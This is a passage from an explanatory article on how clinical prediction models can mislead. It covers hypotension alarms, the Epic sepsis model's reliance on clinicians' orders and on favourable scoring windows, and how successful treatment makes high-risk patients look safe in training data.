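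They argue against using the mean pressure alone on the grounds that any slowly changing quantity predicts its own future. For instance, current heart rate predicted whether heart rate would be below 60 beats per minute ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.973. This explains why the mean pressure scores so well, but the score is still just as relevant to a doctor choosing between the two alarms.

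Davies and colleagues also warn of overtreatment. The best alarm threshold for the mean pressure was 72 mmHg, yet only 18% of readings at exactly 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. The index has a similar problem. Five minutes ahead, at the best threshold for each, the index caught 87% of cases with a specificity of 84%, while the mean pressure caught 86% with a specificity of 86%. A separate analysis of how the two methods reclassified patients favored the index by 7.6% when it weighted missed cases and false alarms equally, and by 45% when it weighted false alarms far more heavily.

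In the forward analysis, the researchers had no record of drugs or other interventions, so they inferred them from sudden rises in pressure, much as in the rule above. Their results were similar when they did not correct for these inferred interventions. Some clinicians could also see the index and may have prevented episodes that it correctly predicted.

Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, point to an erratum that withdrew the main conclusion of one earlier validation study. They want Edwards to revalidate or rebuild the index and show that it improves on a free alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg. The prospective study by Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2024), found that the index had no advantage over a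 mean arterial pressure threshold.

In a randomized trial of 1,598 patients described in the 2022 editorial, extra alerts for low systolic pressure did not reduce hypotension, perhaps because they came only after the pressure had fallen. Enevoldsen and Vistisen reviewed four randomized trials of the index. Three found less hypotension with it, but the largest found no difference. Even the positive trials do not show that the index predicts better than the mean pressure, because any device that draws attention to blood pressure might lead staff to treat it sooner.

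More complex models may still have an advantage at borderline pressures, which the original selection excluded from the negative examples. *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (2025) tested a neural network across hospitals. The network outperformed simpler methods when the patient's state was ambiguous but did about as well as they did in clear cases. The paper recommends adding records of vasopressors and other interventions next.

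## Do deterioration alerts detect illness or the clinicians' own suspicion?

Many hospitals run programs that score every patient every 15 or 20 minutes and alert staff when a score passes a threshold. A common target is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save lives, so an alert is most useful before staff suspect sepsis. But these programs use the hospital's electronic records, which include the orders staff place once they suspect it. A model can therefore perform well in tests by using those orders to flag patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis.

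The best-studied case is a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. Version 1 showed little or no ability to identify sepsis patients before staff acted. Version 2 keeps most of its accuracy before staff act, but most of its alerts are false and researchers tested it on an easier mix of patients.

### How orders and timing carry a judgment

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate data that clinicians initiate, such as an unusual test order, from data they do not, such as the test's result or a routine order.

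Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much an order can reveal. It assumes that, apart from what the model's other inputs already show, the illness affects the order only by making staff worry:

difference in order rates between ill and other patients = (order rate when staff worry − order rate when they don't) × (share of ill patients they worry about − share of other patients they worry about)

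Suppose staff worry about 70% of patients who are developing sepsis and 10% of the rest. They order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they worry about and 5% of those they don't. As a result, 64.5% of the sepsis patients get the test, compared with 13.5% of the others. Knowing that a test was ordered therefore multiplies the odds of sepsis by almost five, before the laboratory has measured anything. If the hospital tested everyone on arrival, knowing about the order wouldn't change the odds.

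The timing of a laboratory test can predict a patient's survival better than the result does. Agniel and colleagues compared the two for 174 kinds of test, and timing predicted three-year survival more accurately for 118 of them. They defined timing as the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Among patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after another count, 78.9% were alive three years later. Among patients who had gone at least a year without a count, 97.4% of those with an abnormally low result and 95.3% of those with an abnormally high one were alive three years later. Doctors seldom repeat the test within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

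The timing of a test does not always reflect a clinician's suspicion. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. An early-morning test may therefore show only that the patient is in the hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a white cell count and survival. They studied survival over years, whereas an alert has to predict the next few hours.

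How often staff measure something can also be a clue. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. Deleting all orders from a model's inputs would not remove this clue, nor would it hide blood draws in a pressure signal. Estimating missing values may not remove it either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a system that estimates missing laboratory values before making its prediction, and states that some information about which tests doctors ordered still gets through.

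### Predicting outcomes from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could do with little more than a list of what staff had done. They used the itemized charges behind patients' bills from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The data contained no vital signs, test results or notes. For example, a charge shows that staff ran a troponin test, which checks for heart damage, but not what the test found.

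The model also received basic details such as age, insurance and type of admission. Its charge data stopped at the end of the first calendar day, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm had only half an hour of charges. The researchers compared its AUROCs with published results from a model that used full electronic records.

| Outcome | Charges and basic details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
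| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as close to the full-record model. That is generous for deaths, where the charges model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%.

The comparison is also rough because the two models had different patients. The full-record results came from two hospitals, and that model was tuned to each hospital and given 24 hours of data. Charges also reflect patients' illness as well as clinicians' suspicion. A charge for a ventilator, for example, is good evidence that the patient could not breathe adequately.

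The study therefore does not prove that full-record models get their accuracy from staff's actions, but it does give a useful benchmark. If a new model predicts hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.89, that does not show that it predicts them better than a model using only billing data.

A model that relies on orders can also be misleading in an individual case. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who fears a dangerous condition and orders a test. A normal result lets the doctor rule the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. The same order can also mean different things in different patients, which may be why their general model predicted outcomes for heart attack patients less well than a model trained only on such patients.

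### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and discourages large weights. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes.

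Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how well the model performed before staff had acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They dated sepsis from when a patient first met either of two official US definitions. The signs of treatment they used were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which checks the blood for bacteria.

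For each hospitalization, the researchers used the highest score the model had given up to a chosen time. They counted a score of 6 or more out of 100 as an alert, as the hospital did.

| Scores used | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

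In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct in a group where 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so alerts at that stage were correct about as often as picking patients at random would have been.

Staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria in 3,193 of the sepsis cases (84.8%). The median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but a quarter came more than 11 hours before. A model that gave warning just before the criteria were met would therefore usually have done so after staff had acted.

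Kamran and colleagues also tried each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores before the first blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before the first fluid order. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the lower AUROC before those orders fits the idea that the model relied on their suspicion. But fluid orders appeared in fewer than 30% of sepsis cases, typically at about the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. Cutting off the data at the first fluid order removed little, so the AUROC would probably have dropped only slightly whatever the model relied on.

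### Why did the AUROC fall from 0.62 to 0.47?

Reliance on orders is only one explanation. Early in a stay, a model also has less information, and the patient may not yet look ill. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. If any model would lose 0.09 by predicting earlier, then earlier prediction accounts for about three-fifths of Epic's drop, and the remaining 0.06 would reflect its use of orders.

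This subtraction is only a guide. Staff judgment also influenced the comparison model, since a worried nurse may take vital signs more often or score a patient differently. Kamran and colleagues also grouped sepsis patients by how many orders they had. Epic's model did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that scarce data also contributed to the gap.

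The scoring method is also a problem because patients had different numbers of scores. Sepsis patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, and the first order usually came earlier. The other patients stayed a median of 86 hours. Those who had none of the orders could be scored until discharge, so they had many more chances of at least one high score.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model's scores are independent random numbers. If one patient has n scores and another has m, the first has the higher maximum with probability n/(n + m). With 5 hours of scores for the sepsis patient and 86 for the other, this is 5/91, so the model's AUROC would be about 0.05 instead of the usual 0.5 for random scores.

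Real scores change slowly from one prediction to the next, so the true effect must be much smaller, but it could still help explain a value below 0.5. The 0.47 does not show that Epic's model ranked patients backwards, and its scores may have contained some early information that the shorter window hid.

The same effect probably inflated the 0.87. Sepsis patients stayed in the hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for patients without sepsis, so counting every score until discharge gave them more chances at a high one. Under that method, the useless model would get 268/(268 + 86), or 0.76.

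Both models in the comparison were tested on the same unequal windows, and the performance of Epic's model still fell further. This is the best evidence in the study that Epic's model relied on staff's orders, but the effect is much smaller than the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 suggests. The cause matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the alert, because the model flagged only one in five sepsis patients before staff had acted, whether it lacked orders or simply lacked data.

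### Version 2 before the first order

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays). The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. A patient counted as having a suspected infection if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics.

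The researchers then moved the cutoff back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order if that order came before the patient met the definition. The positive predictive values below are for an alert threshold that catches 60% of cases before they meet the definition.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
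| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before the first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Moving the cutoff lowered version 2's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in the earlier study. Version 1 was still running in the background at all four systems, where its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, so a change of patients does not fully explain the improvement.

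The 2026 study, however, included people who went home from the emergency department, while Kamran and colleagues' study covered only people admitted to the hospital. The median patient without sepsis in the 2026 study stayed about 5 hours at Emory and MetroHealth, 17 at Michigan and 24 at Oregon, so the imbalance in the number of scores was much smaller.

Patients well enough to go home are also easier to tell apart from sepsis patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, where 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through that department. Part of the high overall score therefore comes from patients whom staff may need little help assessing.

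Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so its scores could not influence anyone's orders. They then repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not drop when they used only scores from before the first blood culture order or the first intravenous antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

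That fall may reflect a different mix of patients in the test group, although it looks like reliance on lactate orders. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common in that group. The analysis may have kept mainly patients who eventually had a lactate test, and these patients would be sicker and harder to tell apart. At the four health systems, moving the cutoff to the first lactate order led to a fall of at most 0.02.

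### False alarms and missing patients

At the 60% threshold, between 74% and 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues also judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that standard, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured performance depends on how its scores are counted. They tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within 8 hours.

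They argue that using one score per patient makes the model look better than it is. For sepsis patients, they took the highest score from the last 8 hours before onset, so earlier false alarms weren't counted. The median patient without sepsis stayed less than 5 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At Michigan, the comparison patients stayed for days, so the unequal windows probably made the model look worse.

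The AUROC of 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues tested locally trained versions of the model and judged individual predictions. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over 8 hours. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common, did not raise the model's score.

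Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for 8 hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, and the model had no reliable score for any of them. So the alert also depends on staff ordering the blood count and the laboratory processing it quickly.

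Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis staff never recognized are therefore also missing from the cases, and correct alerts for them count as false alarms. As a result, the study cannot show whether version 2 finds sepsis that staff would have missed altogether.

Staff at the four health systems could also see version 2's alerts, so an alert might have prompted the culture and antibiotics that then qualified the patient as a sepsis case. This probably did not produce the main result, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, and Dutta and colleagues got similar accuracy when the scores were hidden from staff.

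### What changed between the versions

Epic changed several things at once in version 2 of its sepsis model. The new version combines many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of using its earlier definition, which relied on billing codes.

It is less clear how much treatment information Epic removed from the inputs. Wong and colleagues name the use of antibiotics as a possible reason for version 1's poor performance, and write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about method. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among version 2's inputs, so the model still receives some information about treatment even if Epic dropped antibiotics.

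None of these studies changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show whether the improvement came from the trees, the local training, the new definition or the inputs. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had trained the model locally. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 without local training, which suggests that local training is not essential for a high score per patient, but their patients and their method of choosing scores were different. Version 2 also had an advantage over version 1 in these tests, because the researchers judged both by the definition that Epic had trained version 2 to predict.

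In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

### When the input is valid but comes too late

A model can predict perfectly, use only information that was available at the time, and still never be ahead of the staff. Yang and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a doctor correctly suspects every coming complication and orders a test at 1 pm. The model reads the order and sends an alert at 2 pm, and the complication enters the record at 8 pm. The AUROC is 1 and there is no leakage, but every alert comes an hour after the doctor acted. In their terms:

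warning before the event = warning before recognition + time from recognition to the event

In this example, the apparent warning time is −1 + 7 = 6 hours. If the hospital recorded the complication three hours later, the apparent warning time would grow to nine hours with no change in the model. A long warning time therefore does not show that a model helps. This model would also send no alert for a patient whose complication no doctor suspects.

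To measure how much warning an alert gives before staff recognize a problem, researchers need to know when staff first recognized it. They cannot observe this directly, so they use a recorded event as a stand-in, called a recognition proxy. Yang and colleagues compare four kinds of proxy.

| Recognition proxy | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A note that mentions suspicion | Closest to the thought itself | Staff may write it late or not at all |
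| An order for a test or consultation | Clear time stamp | May be routine rather than a sign of worry |
| The start of treatment | Shows a definite decision | Usually comes after the suspicion |
| A diagnosis code or registry entry | Standardized and easy to extract | May come days later |

A late proxy for clinicians' recognition makes a model look early, since almost any alert would come before a code entered at discharge. But if a hospital routinely tests everyone's lactate on arrival, that order would mark recognition when nobody was worried, and a useful alert an hour later would seem late. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose the proxy in advance and to repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives, as Wong and colleagues did with antibiotic, lactate and culture orders.

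Clinicians may become concerned about a patient before they place even the earliest order. A nurse may worry, check the patient more often and call a doctor, who then orders the culture. The extra vital signs are recorded before the cutoff, so the model can use them. Version 2's AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 therefore shows that it predicts sepsis before the first of these orders, but not that it does so before anyone is concerned.

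Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the drop in AUROC after such a cutoff as the share of performance that came from clinicians' judgment. An earlier cutoff changes which patients remain, how far ahead the model must predict and how common the outcome is. These changes could account for some of Version 1's drop from 0.62 to 0.47, for example.

They set a higher standard for any claim that a model recognizes a change in a patient before the staff do. Reviewers would read each record up to a given time, without knowing the outcome or the model's score, and judge whether the patient had already strayed from the expected course. On the third day after pancreatic surgery, for instance, they would see only the drainage and laboratory results available by 6 am. An alert would support the claim if it came after the change became recognizable but before the recognition proxy. An alert that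 came before the change would be a forecast, which can also be useful but needs different evidence.

None of the Epic studies used such a reference. Creating one would take a lot of expert time, although Yang and colleagues allow for reviewing only a sample of patients or using validated rules. They present formal arguments but no patient data, so it is still unknown how well reviewers would agree on when a change became recognizable.

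Their arguments also suggest that a model that relies on orders could do worst where staff most need help. In one invented example, half of all patients are ill and the model sees only whether a clinician placed an order. Skilled clinicians' decisions to order or not match the patient's condition 90% of the time, and less reliable clinicians' decisions match it 60% of the time. A model trained on an equal mix of both groups' patients predicts a 75% risk of illness after an order and a 25% risk without one.

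The model's average squared error is 0.11 with the skilled clinicians and 0.26 with the less reliable ones, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. Both groups place orders equally often, so a hospital that monitored only the number of orders would not notice the difference.

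## Why can good treatment make high-risk patients look safe to a model?

Treatment can change a model's inputs, as when norepinephrine raises a patient's blood pressure. Treatment that works also changes the label. If intensive care saves a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient is recorded as a survivor. A model trained on such records learns that similar patients are at low risk, which is true only as long as doctors keep treating them.

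### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The care there was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

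The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma error, they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Logistic regression had made the same error, but they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

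Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. Each record had 46 features from the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. The researchers used a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Because the terms are separate, a doctor can check whether each curve makes sense. Their version also had 10 terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

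The asthma graph showed the same lower risk of death as before. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of these effects in what appear to be the same records. The odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For example, asthma lowers a predicted risk of 10.9% to 8.9%.

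None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received, so the model cannot be used to confirm that intensive care explains the pattern. *Transparent ML*, a set of slides by Caruana (2017), adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The explanation affects how dangerous the error is, because patients who come in early might keep some of that advantage even if the hospital sent them home with antibiotics, but they would lose the benefit of intensive care.

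### A worked example

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 very sick patients and 1,000 less sick ones. Without treatment, 30% of the very sick patients would die, but the hospital treats them all and only 8% die. It leaves the less sick patients untreated, and 12% die. If treatment cut their risk by the same proportion, 3.2% would die. The table shows deaths in each group.

| | If untreated | If treated | In the hospital's records | After the hospital follows the model |
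|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 300 | 80 | 80 | 300 |
| Milder | 120 | 32 | 120 | 32 |
| Total | 420 | 112 | 200 | 332 |

A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 8% for the very sick and 12% for the milder patients. Both predictions are accurate. But if the hospital has room to treat 1,000 patients and chooses those with the higher predicted risk, it treats the milder group, and deaths rise from 200 to 332. A larger dataset would make the two estimates more precise but would not change which group is ranked as higher risk.

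In this example, the mistake would show in the model's test scores only after the extra patients had died. Its AUROC would fall from 0.56 on the old records to 0.26 on the new ones.

### Round-number thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a memorable number. Suppose untreated risk starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points for each unit of some blood test, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat everyone above 3.5, the risk is 17.5% just below that value and 8.75% just above it. If different doctors instead start treatment at different values between 3 and 5, the drop becomes a hump. A patient at 5, whom every doctor treats, then has a risk of 12.5%, while an untreated patient at 3 has a risk of 15%.

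Lengerich and colleagues looked for both sudden steps and reversed risk in the pneumonia records, which came from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and in three successive versions of MIMIC, an intensive care archive from a Boston hospital. The MIMIC versions had 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations.

Their model was again additive, with curves built from decision trees because trees can represent a sudden jump that smoother methods would blur. They refitted it on 100 random resamples of the data to see how much each curve varied. They then applied two tests to each curve:

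- **Steps.** The test replaces the curve around a threshold with a straight line and compares how well the two versions fit the outcomes. The statistic is the log-likelihood of the data under the original curve minus the log-likelihood under the straightened one, so a large positive value favors a real step.
- **Reversals.** The test looks for a point where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores dips, because a dip in the middle of a curve is usually just the healthy range.

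In the pneumonia data, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. In the intensive care data, the clearest reversal was in blood sodium, which is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L. Risk rose as sodium went above 145, as expected, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than those at 145. Staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150. This pattern appeared in all three versions of MIMIC, although the second version includes many of the same admissions as the first.

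Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the newest data, risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, a reversal that had grown stronger over time. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Earlier data also had steps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, which later smoothed out, while a step at 80 remained.

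Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving more patients with moderately raised creatinine the care that sicker patients get could save lives. The curves make this worth investigating but don't prove it. Dialysis use first rises at 3 mg/dL, where the most dangerous range begins, so more dialysis did not go with lower risk there. Patients on long-term dialysis also often have very high creatinine while otherwise stable, which could lower the average risk at the highest creatinine levels. Dialysis also has its own risks, which might outweigh the benefit for patients with milder kidney failure.

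A strange curve can also come from how staff record data. In the pneumonia model, risk barely changed for heart rates between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the records used 0, meaning "normal or not measured", for all patients whose rates fell within it. They also warn that adding or removing other features can change a curve. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies can establish whether the thresholds themselves cause the extra deaths.

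### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

The pneumonia model's predictions are good estimates of risk under usual care, which is the chance of a bad outcome if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the training data. They are poor estimates of risk without treatment, which is the chance of a bad outcome if doctors withhold the treatment. For the very sick patients in the worked example, the risk is 8% under usual care and 30% without treatment.

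An insurer predicting deaths among its members needs to know their risk under usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without hospital treatment. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual ways of handling treatment in the data do not give a patient's risk without treatment. Many developers ignore treatment. QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 years. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those years. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people later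 took the drug that the doctor is now considering.

Making treatment an input does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether a person takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it predicts a 15% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Changing the input to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. The medication itself is unlikely to raise the risk. People who take it tend to have had high blood pressure for some time, and the model has no input for an earlier diagnosis. Training only on people who don't take the medication would give about the same 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with.

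Adjusting for a consequence of the exposure can also mislead. A study of 17 million UK adults found a lower risk of COVID-19 death in smokers after adjusting for lung disease and other conditions. Smoking causes lung disease, so this adjustment removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers warned against interpreting the result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result nearly led France to exclude smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

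### What it takes to estimate risk without treatment

No record shows what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Researchers have to infer it from other patients, and this works only under certain assumptions. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, list three:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** After researchers account for the measured differences between treated and untreated patients, the two groups would have had the same risk under the same treatment. PREDICT fails here if it lacks the diagnosis that led doctors to prescribe the drug.
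- **Positivity.** Among every relevant kind of patient, doctors treat some and leave others untreated. The worked example fails here, since the hospital treated all of its very sick patients. Its records contain no information about how many would have died without treatment.
- **Consistency.** A treatment has the same effect however a patient came to receive it.

When the assumptions hold, one method is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. It counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they actually got. Suppose doctors treat 80% of 1,000 very sick patients and 20% of 1,000 milder ones. That leaves 200 very sick patients untreated, of whom 60 die, and 800 milder ones, of whom 96 die. The overall risk among untreated patients is 15.6%, which underestimates the risk without treatment for all 2,000 patients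 because most of the untreated had milder disease. With weighting, each untreated very sick patient counts as five people and each untreated milder patient as 1.25. The weighted risk is 21%, which is what the hospital would see if it treated nobody. Weighting could not produce this estimate if doctors had treated every very sick patient, because there would be no untreated very sick patients to weight.

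Intensive care adds a complication because doctors keep revising treatment. They give a vasopressor for low blood pressure, the drug changes the next reading, and that reading affects the next dose. Ordinary adjustment for blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect, while leaving blood pressure out would confuse that effect with the severity of the illness. Techniques called G methods address this problem. They include weighting at each time step and the parametric G formula, which simulates how patients would progress under a chosen treatment plan. Reinforcement learning, which searches for the treatment rule with the best expected outcome, depends on the same assumptions.

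Correcting for this feedback can change a study's conclusion. Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 intensive care studies, 17 of which estimated a treatment's effect both with and without the correction. In three of those 17, the estimated effect switched direction. Yet only seven of the 79 studies mentioned all three assumptions, and 54 did not mention positivity.

A randomized trial makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, even on differences nobody measured. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* describes combining trial data with records from the population where doctors will use the model. If no trial has withheld a treatment, the assumptions needed to predict outcomes without it remain partly a matter of judgment. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*,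 a prostate cancer paper, calls the extra assumptions untestable.

### Predicting the start of treatment

Developers can avoid the missing outcome by predicting the doctors' decision instead. Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, trained a model on 17,655 intensive care patients to predict whether staff would start a catecholamine or similar drug to support the circulation within the next 15 minutes. The inputs were two hours of mean arterial pressure, the patient's details and other current treatments. The model's AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.686 for a simpler model that used only the latest pressure.

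Staff started such a drug in only about 0.2% of the 15-minute periods, so even this model gave mostly false alarms. At a threshold that caught at least 80% of the starts, its positive predictive value was 0.43%, or about one correct alarm in 230.

One advantage of using the start of treatment as the label is that the hospital records it directly. Staff often started treatment while blood pressure was still above 65 mmHg, so the label also captures judgments that a fixed limit misses. But it is a recognition proxy, meaning that it shows when doctors acted rather than when they should have. A model that predicts it perfectly would copy any habit of treating too late or waiting for the pressure to reach a round number.

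### How a deployed model changes its own training data

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's alerts can recreate the asthma pattern. An alert leads doctors to treat a patient who would otherwise have died. The record then shows a dangerously ill patient who survived, and developers may use that record to retrain the model.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data from 130,000 critical care patients in New York and Boston. In one experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. To simulate doctors using the model in the next period, they changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

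When treatment prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one round of retraining. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model gave many more false alarms.

Successful treatment may not account for all of this loss. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when treatment reversed 5% of the predicted deaths, and only to 0.41 when it reversed 50%. At every level of use, the simulation also turned 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model predicted they would survive.

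Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and a model flags 90 of them and correctly clears 540 of the patients who would survive. Preventing 5% of the predicted deaths saves four or five patients, while neglect adds about five deaths among patients who looked well. These added deaths are very hard to predict, so catching 90% of all deaths requires a lower alarm threshold. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages the model even without neglect, but their main figures include the effect of neglect.

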